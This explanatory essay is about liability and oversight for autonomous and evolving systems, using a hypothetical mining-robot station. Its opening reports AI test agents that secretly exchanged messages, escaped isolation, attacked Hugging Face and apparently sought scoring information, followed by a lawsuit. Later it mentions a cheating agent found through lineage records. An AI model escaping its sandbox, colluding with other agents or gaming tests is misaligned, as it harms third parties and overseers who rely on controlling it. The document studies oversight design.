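OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, now faces the practical question of whether a court will accept that surprising conduct was foreseeable. In July 2026, it tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to work separately and without internet access. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as specified. METR found that they seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

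The case resembles the mine because the conduct emerged among many agents that built on one another's discoveries, without anyone at OpenAI telling them to attack. Nobody bred these agents, and they had no offspring, but some of their conduct may also have come from an earlier process of selection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it.

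California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety.

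OpenAI's own account contains evidence for both sides. In the company's favour, it had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown security flaws, so nobody could have been expected to predict that exact route. On the other hand, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those events were. The company already used software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

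If a court follows the reasoning in *Hughes*, exactly how the harm happened matters little. OpenAI was testing whether agents could break into software, and it had seen some of them get out of bounds, so by July at the latest it was foreseeable that they might break into somebody else's computers. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have expected an attack by hundreds of agents over several days. It probably won't help OpenAI much that one team saw the warning but managers didn't understand it, since courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to their employer. The same rule would count against a mining company whose crew had found the cable insulation.

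OpenAI says no human directed the attack. This is apparently true, but where AB 316 applies, it is no longer a defence on its own. In a statement reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson objected that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Suing only one of them may be unfair, but if they had all identified the problem, OpenAI can less easily argue that it couldn't have foreseen it.

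The complaint also covers later events, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent allegedly escaped during a training run. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before anyone intervened. By then OpenAI could not have said that it had never seen an agent escape. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public.

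No court has ruled on these allegations. The court may never decide how foreseeable the attack was, because OpenAI could settle, or the state could win on its claim about misleading statements alone. The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is very little for a company of that size. The court could count violations in other ways, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

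### The mine in court

The table applies these rules to the original accident, in which robots earned points for any metal and nobody checked the grippers. AB 316 appears separately, although it only removes a defence from claims the miner could bring anyway. Whether he can sue his own employer varies. Germany, like California, generally replaces such claims with accident insurance. It isn't obvious how the German rule fits with the directive, which forbids national law from excluding a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

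| | Who pays | What the miner must prove | Which defence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault (negligence) | The laboratory if it was careless, and the company too where employees can sue their employer | Carelessness, an injury of a foreseeable kind, and a causal link between them | The defendant took reasonable care, or no reasonable person would have foreseen this kind of harm |
| Fault in California, with AB 316 | The laboratory, while the company normally provides workers' compensation | The same as in any negligence claim | Unforeseeability, lack of causation, or the fault of others, but not the robot's autonomy |
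| EU product liability | The company as maker of the robots, unless accident insurance replaces the claim, and the laboratory as maker of the software | A defect, an injury and a causal link, with the help of presumptions in complex cases, but no carelessness | Nobody could have discovered the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. The laboratory can also argue that the defect arose after the software had left its control |

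## Does naming someone responsible keep people in control?

Liability rules mostly determine who pays after a robot has injured somebody. Eiben and colleagues think responsibility also matters earlier, because nobody can control an evolving process effectively unless people have taken charge of particular parts of it. This is too strong as a general claim, since the station's limit of twenty robots a day works even if nobody feels responsible for it, and so would a printer that can't make sharp edges. But some safeguards need constant revision, so somebody has to keep watching how the system evolves. Eiben and colleagues compare controlling evolving robots to an arms race, and Charles Ofria had to change his screening test twice because his digital organisms kept evolving ways past it.

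Suppose the mining company puts a supervisor in charge of the station's safety. Naming her can prevent the accident in week 40 only if it gives her a reason to watch, leads her to look for the right information and gets her to intervene early enough. She also needs the power to intervene, or the determination to demand it. Even if each of these four steps were 80 percent likely to succeed once the earlier ones had, all four would succeed only 41 percent of the time.

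No one seems to have tested whether naming someone responsible keeps people in control of any step in an evolutionary process. The evidence comes from experiments with flight simulators, job applications, drones and dice. In most of them, as at the mine, a person relies on a machine that usually works, but these experiments last minutes or hours rather than the mine's 40 weeks.

### Does accountability make people check?

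In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that their instruments never did. The aid missed six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid still improved overall performance, from 84 to 89 correct responses. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors.

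Experiments on whether telling people they are responsible makes them check automation more have had mixed results. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that, in a flight simulation, people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but they may have been conscientious people who would have checked anyway.

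A more recent attempt also failed. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave 93 people, mostly students, a computer system that rated job applicants. Participants chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, and the system misjudged three of the ten each time. One group received only basic instructions. A second also learned that such systems make errors. The researchers told a third group that they were legally obliged to check the ratings, were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

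The third group felt more responsible but didn't check significantly more than the first. In the first task, its members opened about 10 pages of detailed information each, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions and 15 in the group that knew about errors. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of responsibility. None of the groups chose better applicants than the others, perhaps because the task was easy.

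Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability improves performance when people answer for how they decide and not just for the result. This idea is supported by earlier research, but it doesn't explain their own finding very well, because people in their third group expected to explain their reasoning.

There is somewhat better evidence for telling people how a system fails. In a second experiment by Skitka, students followed wrong instructions from the aid 3.8 times out of 6 after normal training. Telling them that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying "Verify" each time. Teaching them about the specific mistakes people make with such aids reduced the number to 2.6, but didn't help them notice events that the aid had missed. The mine's supervisor would therefore probably benefit more from the laboratory's warning about robots that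 take metal from equipment than from a letter saying that safety is her responsibility.

### Setting a goal without asking how

A supervisor may also have a reason not to look. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls that nobody else could see, and paid them one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Of the people who reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest.

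Other participants had a machine report for them. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as what to report after rolling a three, and about 75 percent of them asked for honest reports. The share was about 50 percent among those who chose example data for the machine to learn from, and about 15 percent among those who only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The experiment had 597 participants. A second experiment, in which 801 participants could choose whether to use the machine, gave very similar results.

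Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid telling a machine to lie because it would make them feel dishonest, but are more willing to ask for profit and let the machine work out how to get it. The stakes were a few cents and the lies did no obvious harm, so the exact percentages wouldn't apply to a mine. The researchers also had to define honesty differently for each method, although their main results held when they compared the reported numbers directly.

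Someone who writes a fitness function is in a similar position to the people with the dial, because she says what she wants and leaves the method open. At the mine, everyone wanted metal and nobody wanted an injury, and they could get metal from the cables without anyone writing that instruction down. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent based on its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. The site crews also choose by past results when they pick parents from a list of high scorers.

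It therefore matters what the company makes its supervisor responsible for. If her job is to keep the station supplied with metal, appointing her could make things worse, because she does best by not asking questions. If she has to explain every month where the metal came from, she can't do her job without finding out.

### Two inspectors

If one inspector spots 70 percent of dangerous grippers, adding a second who is equally good and completely independent would raise this to 91 percent, because both would miss only 9 in 100. But people who know that someone else is checking may not work as hard. In Skitka's second experiment, 48 pairs made as many errors as 48 people working alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes studies where people monitored an automated chemical plant, and each member of a pair checked less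 than people working alone. In one study, the pair together checked no more than a single person did.

Cymek's own experiments had better results for pairs. In each, people searched images for rare targets, with about 20 working alone and 40 working in pairs, one after the other. The second person spent less time searching when she could see what the first had marked, but neither slacked off when she couldn't. Pairs found more targets than people working alone in both experiments, although they also raised more false alarms in the first. The company could therefore use two inspectors, but they should work one after the other, and the second shouldn't see the first one's results.

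People may also feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment with 300 people in which readers of a story about a legal decision rated the human's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 when an AI system did little of the work, and at 3.9 when it did most of it. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since participants were judging a story that specified how much authority the human had. But in an evolutionary process the machine does nearly all the design work, so the people around it may well feel that the result has little to do with them.

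### Seeing a problem and stopping the station

Even a conscientious supervisor can monitor the wrong things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people who only set objectives and review overall performance notice harm to individuals late. The same is true of a supervisor who looks only at the robots' weekly scores.

Giving the supervisor more detail may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports on user studies in which people checked an AI agent's work. With the usual log of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. A display that makes the supervisor more confident but no more accurate could be worse than having no display.

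Being responsible can even make people slower to intervene. In 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to decide how a company should invest its research money. When an investment went badly, students who had chosen it themselves put more money into it than students who had taken over someone else's choice. Stopping would have meant admitting a mistake. So the manager who persuaded the company to buy the station is a poor choice to decide when to shut it down.

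The supervisor also needs options that make a difference. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but for some participants the software allowed only four, two or one of them. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other participants did. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

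The participants with one option also made the best decisions in the earlier emergencies, because the software had removed all the wrong options. The software made the drone safer, and the human contributed almost nothing. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases. A company that wants a machine to make a decision because the machine is better at it should say so and take responsibility for what the machine does. It shouldn't employ someone to press the only button and then blame her when something goes wrong, because that would make her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

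Explanations can also help create scapegoats. Lima and colleagues argue that a system that gives reasons for its decisions may look like something people can blame, which draws attention away from its designers. It may also make the people affected by its decisions appear to have control that they don't. If a robot logged that it cut the cable because the cable had no warning tag, a manager could use the log to blame the injured worker for not attaching one.

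There is no good experimental evidence that people who are made responsible will demand the power they lack. Participants in these experiments couldn't ask for more control. Something similar did happen outside the laboratory after 2002, when American law began to require chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally. Many then made the managers below them certify their own figures. This may have improved the accounts, but it also gave the executives someone to blame. The mine's supervisor might similarly demand the right to stop the station, or she might just make every crew sign a form.

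The company can make the better outcome more likely by giving her that right when it appoints her. She should also be able to turn the job down, or to state in writing which powers she needs but lacks. If the company ignores the statement and an accident follows, it will find it hard to blame her.

### Months in which nothing happens

Even a capable supervisor with the right powers may stop paying attention. If 1 robot in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier calculation, a dangerous one leaves the assembly line about every seven weeks. If the safety test also wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless robots, it will raise about seven false alarms a week, or roughly 50 for every real one. A supervisor who has investigated 50 false alarms in a row will be tempted to skip the next alarm.

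Radiologists and airport screeners have the same problem. According to Cymek, breast cancer screening finds only three to five cancers per 1,000 cases, and people are more likely to miss targets they rarely see. Airports respond by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays. The mining company could similarly hide a few sharpened grippers among those the supervisor examines and tell her afterwards which she missed.

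This would also measure how well the supervisor does her job. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that someone has to establish how reliable human oversight is, and that overseers should meet a recorded standard. If she found only 12 of the last 20 planted grippers, the company would know it couldn't rely on her inspections alone.

But planted grippers only test for dangers that somebody has already thought of. An inspector who gets good at finding sharp edges may overlook a blade that stays folded during inspection. Someone therefore has to keep changing the planted examples as the population evolves, preferably a person who looks for new ways robots might earn points. The supervisor should also spend some time on robots that have passed every test, because those will breed.

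### What the prospect of paying adds

An individual's sense of responsibility doesn't achieve much if her employer has no reason to listen to her. Liability can provide that reason. Suppose a station earns €300,000 a year after all its costs, including every precaution a court would expect. It still injures one miner a year on average, and each injury causes €400,000 of harm. Under negligence law, the company has taken reasonable care, so it pays nothing and keeps the station open, even though the harm exceeds the station's earnings. Under strict liability, the company would lose €100,000 a year, so it would have a reason to close the station, build fewer robots or keep people out of the tunnels.

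The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence and strict liability can both make a firm careful, but only strict liability also makes it consider how much of a risky activity to do. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to take precautions that courts can't easily assess. A judge can find out whether anyone inspected the grippers, but would struggle to decide whether the laboratory chose the safest of a dozen possible scoring rules.

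Strict liability can also discourage useful activities. In an earlier example, evolved robots prevented two roof-fall injuries a year and caused one injury. If the company pays for the injury caused by a robot and a public scheme pays for roof falls, the company loses money by switching to the safer system. It would have the right incentive if it paid for both kinds of injury.

Liability has little effect on firms that can't pay or that victims can't trace. If injured people could trace only a quarter of the injuries in the example to the station, the company would expect to pay €100,000 a year instead of €400,000, and running the station would be profitable again. Courts could in theory correct this by making the company pay four times the damages for each injury people did trace, but a bill of €1.6 million might bankrupt it. A company that pays only for harms people can trace also has a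 reason to keep poor records, so the law would have to penalise missing records directly.

Still, money and law may influence people who pay little attention to ethics. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI systems. All six thought considering ethics was useful for their organisation, but said their development practices didn't do it. They tended to think about responsibility in terms of finances, customers and legal requirements. The one working on medical software said strict regulations had already settled many of the ethical questions.

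The interviewees had taken some steps to prevent harm, but they left the main responsibility to users. One of them, who made software for factories, said that workers at a paper plant didn't need to know what happened inside the software. As Vakkuri and colleagues note, developers expected users to judge a system's suggestions without understanding the system. We can't tell from six interviews from 2019 how common this was, let alone how companies behave now. But a company that handed the mine's crews a list of high scorers and called the choice theirs would be doing the same thing.

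### Reporting without blame

The prospect of punishment also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. A crew that kept a robot with cable insulation in its hopper may throw the insulation away rather than report it. Fear of blame can lead to useless precautions too. In a survey that David Studdert and colleagues published in 2005, 93 percent of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering tests that the patient didn't need. A frightened supervisor might stop the station over every scratched gripper, or order tests that look good in a file but give her no useful information.

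Aviation has dealt with the concealment of mistakes by separating reporting from punishment. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake there. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

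Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. It removes people's names before sharing their reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that protected aviation staff who reported their mistakes. Reports to the Danish air traffic control service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made it an offence not to report, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the protection. But nobody thinks flying suddenly became 60 times more dangerous, so most of these mistakes must have been happening before without anyone reporting them.

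People are still responsible under no-blame reporting. A captain is still in charge of her aircraft, and Danish controllers are still accountable for failing to report. At the mine, the company could promise not to discipline a crew that reports cable insulation within a day, even if the crew had ignored it the week before, but still discipline a crew that hid it.

The injured worker might object that such a promise protects the people who hurt him. But it needn't affect his compensation, particularly under strict liability, where the company would have to pay him regardless of what the crews had reported. The company would therefore gain less by discouraging reports. The promise should protect only the people who report. A manager who read about the insulation and kept the station running would still have to answer for that.

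## How can an evolving system be set up so that someone can answer for it?

The mine's supervisor can answer for the robots only if the laboratory and the company have set up the process so that she can understand it and intervene. The most detailed account of what this requires comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had worked out in detail what made control meaningful. Having a person present isn't enough, because that person might do nothing but push a button when a light comes on.

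*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system has to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. A system can meet both conditions without anyone steering it. Meaningful human control remains a contested concept in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, but the two conditions are precise enough to apply to the mine.

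### Responding to the right reasons

To find out what a system tracks, we have to ask what it would do if the facts were different. A thermometer tracks the temperature because the mercury would stand lower if the room were colder. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this with an image classifier that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf pictures it was trained on had snow in the background, and it had learned to recognise the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

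The mine's scoring rule would have given robots points for bringing back metal even if it was part of a live cable, which the company would have had good reason to leave alone. The rule failed this test in week 1, long before anyone was hurt, even though robots that brought back scrap appeared to be doing what the company wanted. A fixed classifier needs testing only once for a given use, but an evolving population needs repeated testing because it may pass in week 1 and fail in week 20.

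The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count, or require them to be good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war has meaningful human control, and is culpable, if the weapon does what he wants. So meaningful human control makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't make a system safe. Someone still has to decide that the station should respond to the miners' reasons as well as the production manager's.

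### Someone who understands

Tracing in this sense goes further than tracing a drunk driver's blame back to his first drink, because it is meant to ensure that somebody is able and willing to prevent the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The mine could easily have the same problem if the laboratory understands the scoring rule but it is the company that feels responsible for the tunnels.

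Eiben and colleagues apply both conditions to evolving robots and add that people should be able to monitor the process, as a customer follows a parcel. They think central reproduction and good predictions would do much to meet the tracking condition, because people could see whether the robots still served human interests and stop the process if they didn't. They find tracing harder because nobody yet understands such evolution well enough. Studying evolving robots might eventually provide that understanding.

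How hard tracing is depends on what the supervisor has to understand. Adrian Thompson couldn't explain every cell in his evolved circuit, but he knew the temperatures at which it worked. Similarly, the supervisor might not need to predict what the robots will be like in week 40, but she does need to know what earns points, what shortcuts evolution tends to find and how the current robots differ from the first ones. The laboratory could test her by showing her designs that went wrong in simulated mines and asking what worries her about them. Tracking is probably harder than Eiben and colleagues suggest, because a person who counts robots and reads forecasts may still miss what the robots have started to respond to.

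### One place to build robots

Eiben and colleagues' first control measure is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility. There, people can count the robots, limit how many are built each day, test new ones before release and stop evolution with a "kill switch". Eiben and colleagues think robots are very unlikely to reproduce elsewhere, but suggest guarding against it by controlling the supply of an essential ingredient. In the mine, that ingredient could be processors, since the station can print grippers but not processors. If the mine contains only 160 processors, it can't contain more than 160 working robots, wherever they were built.

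Stopping the station doesn't stop the robots already in the tunnels, so the supervisor needs another switch to stop them. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation requires something like this for machines that move and work autonomously. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop such a machine remotely or send it to a safe position, and must receive alerts about dangerous situations. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to operate. The old Machinery Directive ends on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions.

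These rules concern what a machine is doing now. A supervisor could see where every robot is and how it is moving without learning that its gripper has changed since the spring. According to a European Parliament summary, the regulation also requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". But a gripper isn't normally a safety component, so the company can't assume that an outside assessor will look at it.

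### Reading the design before building it

Every new robot starts as a genotype stored in a file. Eiben and colleagues point out that people can examine this file and destroy it if it fails a safety test, before anyone builds the robot.

Reviewing the changes in new robots needn't take long. Suppose a genotype has 50 features, each with a 2 percent chance of changing when a robot reproduces. A new robot then has one changed feature on average, and a person who spends a minute on each change can review a week's 140 robots in under two and a half hours. She should also compare the new robots with the founding ones, because by week 40 about 27 of the 50 features in a typical line of descent will have changed at least once, though no single week's list would have looked alarming.

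A file can show that an edge is two millimetres thick, but it may not show what the robot will do with that edge, especially if the control software is a large table of numbers. The file also leaves out anything the robot learns after assembly. The supervisor therefore has to test the robot's behaviour too, and tests can miss rare failures. Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between how useful an evolving system is and how controllable it is. If the laboratory allowed only blunt shapes, the files would be easier to check, but the robots might not be able to free stuck scrap.

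### Looking ahead

Simulation would let the supervisor see where the population is heading and intervene before it gets there. Nobody can yet predict the evolution of real robots in detail, but Eiben and colleagues note that people can record a robot's communications, sensor readings and internal processes, and use these records to improve the simulation.

A model can become wrong without anyone noticing. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a simulated check becomes less reliable as the real robot's body diverges from the simulated one. They suggest allowing smaller changes when the model is less certain. A robot with a new hand, for example, should make only small corrections until it has some experience. The station could apply the same principle to bodies. If sharp grippers are new to the simulator, the station should build one for the test hall before it builds twenty for the tunnels.

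The supervisor should be able to find out quickly whether a prediction was right, as weather forecasters do. If the model predicts that 30 robots will have the edge in week 21 and she counts 60, she has a reason to stop building until someone can explain the difference.

Nguyen and colleagues also want people to be able to pause evolution and roll back to an earlier version known to be good. The company could roll back by storing every genotype and rebuilding the robots from, say, week 10. But a rollback can't undo an injury, and it helps only if somebody knows which week's robots were good.

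### Values that survive inheritance

Another measure, "value loading", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People would give the robots goals that keep them from becoming dangerous, such as having no drive to reproduce outside the station. Eiben and colleagues warn that evolution can change these goals like any other feature, so the station has to check that every newborn robot still has them.

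Suppose the laboratory puts a rule against cutting live cables into the founding genotype. If the rule has a 2 percent chance of being lost at each reproduction, fewer than half the lines will still have it in week 40, even if losing it brings no advantage. If robots without the rule collect more metal, the rule will disappear faster.

It would be safer to keep the rule out of the genotype and have the station install the same sealed device in every robot. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recommends similar protection for automated laboratories, where even the most capable planning software should be physically unable to override a safety interlock. But the robot's body can still evolve in ways that make the device ineffective. If the device detects current at the gripper's tip and a later gripper has a blade in front of the tip, the robot will cut before the device detects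 the current. The station therefore has to test the device and the body together.

### Two kinds of record

In case robots evolve to stop sharing their data, Eiben and colleagues propose requiring a recorder in each one, like an aircraft's black box. *IEEE P7001*, which presents a proposed standard on transparency, also describes such recorders as essential. Investigators need to know what happened before an accident and, ideally, how the machine reached its decisions. At the mine, the recorder could show whether the robot had detected the current before it cut the cable. The station would have to copy the data before taking the robot apart for components.

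The recorder can't show why the mine was full of robots with sharp grippers. Tracing that requires a lineage record, which lists every variant, its parents, what changed and why somebody kept it. Such a record exposed the cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact AI agents to keep lineage records of the agents' instructions, memories, tools and settings, and of the models that score the agents. The scoring models matter because a change in what earns points can change how a whole population evolves.

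The record should also include people's decisions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, want decisions and their effects to be linked in both directions. Someone making a decision should be aware of her responsibility for its effects, and anyone who starts from an effect should be able to find the decisions behind it. They acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. At the mine, an investigator could start with the gripper that cut the cable, trace it back to one robot in week 1, and see which crews had kept its ancestors and who had left the scoring rule unchanged.

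The hardest entry to get right will be the reason somebody kept a robot. "High score" explains very little, because it is true of nearly every parent. An entry like "Brought back 40 kilograms of copper" would give a reader something to ask about.

### Can it become a lineage?

Rana and Singh's "evolvability risk assessment" checks for an evolutionary loop by looking for five properties: replication, inheritance, variation, selection and access to the outside world. The mine's robots have all five. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had persistent instructions, a way to change them and internet access, but as far as anyone knows it didn't copy itself. It still did harm, so a system can be dangerous without being fully evolvable. The assessment covers only one source of danger, but ordinary tests of a model's abilities can miss it.

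Rana and Singh would then attach conditions to an agent's release. The agent couldn't acquire its own cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It would run in a restricted environment, with an independent log of its riskier actions. Developers would set tests in advance to confirm that people could still shut it down in unfamiliar situations. Each approved variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

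At the mine, charging points could refuse any robot without a valid signature. Revoking the signatures of all robots with the sharp edge would have removed about 6 robots in week 11, but 126 of the 140 in week 40. The longer the company waited, the more robots it would lose by revoking signatures, and the more tempting it would be to wait another week.

Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are prohibitions and requirements, and none includes a number. They don't say how much variation is too much, or whether three of the five properties are enough to require controls. Lineage records could provide some of the missing numbers. For example, a regulator could require a person to review any change to a tool once the change has reached 5 percent of the population. This rule would have triggered a review of the sharp edge in week 12.

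### What the safeguards can't do

Any imperfect safeguard selects for whatever gets past it, so somebody has to keep revising the genotype checks, the tests of newborn robots and the simulations. The company should also keep people and robots apart, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists.

The people who operate the safeguards are another weakness. A crew that grows fond of a robot may give it extra energy or let it reproduce, which spreads the features that made it a favourite. Crews could choose parents from numbered records without pictures, but they could still become fond of the robots they work with, so the decision to stop the process shouldn't depend on them alone.

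Some people may think that the robots deserve protection. Eiben and colleagues give two possible reasons. The robots reproduce, which biologists treat as a crucial difference between life and non-life, and they are products of evolution and not only of human design. Using the kill switch might then seem like killing a living being. These reasons are weak by themselves, since bacteria also reproduce and are products of evolution, and few people object to killing them. A capacity to suffer would be a much better reason, but neither reproduction nor evolution shows that a robot can suffer.

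Someone who wanted to protect the population could still accept some uses of the switch, because stopping the station destroys no existing robot and the company can restart the population from stored genotypes, which nobody can do with most extinct species. They would find it harder to defend taking old robots apart for components. The company should settle the question before the station opens, because a supervisor who starts to wonder about it during an emergency may hesitate too long.

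### Matching duties to powers

King argues that responsibility should depend on who controls an action, who knows of the risk or could foresee it, who can prevent harm, and who has formal duties. These may be different people. At the mine, the laboratory knew more about the risk and the company had more control. King proposes that an institution draw up a "responsibility map" before it uses an autonomous system. The map would state who authorises the system's work, monitors it, can suspend it, investigates failures, reports incidents and is accountable. He is writing about AI systems that do science, but the idea suits the mine well. Drawing up the map gives both firms a chance to notice that the person with the duty lacks the knowledge, and to fix this.

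Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, which is useful for checking such a map. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that if someone couldn't see what was happening, stop it or intervene in time, responsibility has followed "proximity rather than control". It suggests, as one option, moving the responsibility to whoever already has the controls, but sometimes it would be better to move the controls. For example, if only the production manager can stop the station, the company should give the supervisor a switch, because the manager has a reason not to stop it.

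The supervisor needs time to act as much as she needs authority. She can't reasonably answer for failing to stop a robot from cutting a cable, which can take seconds, but she can answer for approving that week's designs, because she had hours to look at them.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) sets a more demanding standard. Before deployment, each party would document its obligations and the limits of its power to intervene, and people would rehearse what to do after an incident. Someone would also verify every combination of components that might operate together. No one could meet the last requirement for an evolving population. If each of 50 features had only two versions, there would be more than a million billion combinations. The station can check only the designs it is about to build, which is a good reason to require someone to approve every generation.

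### A responsibility map for the mine

The map below covers the original mine, with the laboratory as designer and the company as operator. The station builds a generation only after the supervisor approves it, so a missed deadline reduces production rather than safety. Anyone underground can stop the robots without asking permission. Since the supervisor may be reluctant to admit that she approved a bad generation, somebody else decides when to restart them.

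| Task | Who does it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Set the fitness function | The laboratory's lead engineer, with the supervisor's written agreement to every change | A list from the company of everything in the tunnels that could earn points, and notice of any bonus that rewards the crews for metal |
| Approve each generation | The supervisor | The changes since last week and since week 1, the test results, and answers from the laboratory before building starts |
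| Watch | The supervisor or a named deputy on every shift, with reports from the crews | Time for the job, alerts from the robots, and records of where the metal came from |
| Stop | Anyone underground for the robots, and the supervisor or her deputy for the station | Separate switches, and a promise that nobody will be punished for an honest false alarm |
| Investigate | The mines inspectorate | The data recorders, the lineage record, and the right to question both firms and tell the injured worker what it finds |
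| Pay | The company's insurer first, unless public accident insurance pays, and then the laboratory for its share | Compulsory insurance, and a contract that divides the cost between the firms without limiting the worker's claim |

Both firms should sign the map before the station builds its first robot, and each person named in it should be able to refuse a task if they lack the powers it requires. The laboratory can't hand over the fitness function and leave, because the map gives the laboratory's engineer a continuing job. If the laboratory wants to leave, the company has to find someone else who understands the fitness function or stop the station.

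A map includes only the tasks somebody has thought of, and even at the careful mine, nobody thought of rock falls. The supervisor should therefore meet the laboratory and the crews every month to discuss anything that doesn't fit a row of the table. They should also rehearse an accident, preferably on a night shift. If the deputy can't find the switch for the station, or the robots take ten minutes to stop, the company can fix the problem before anyone gets hurt.
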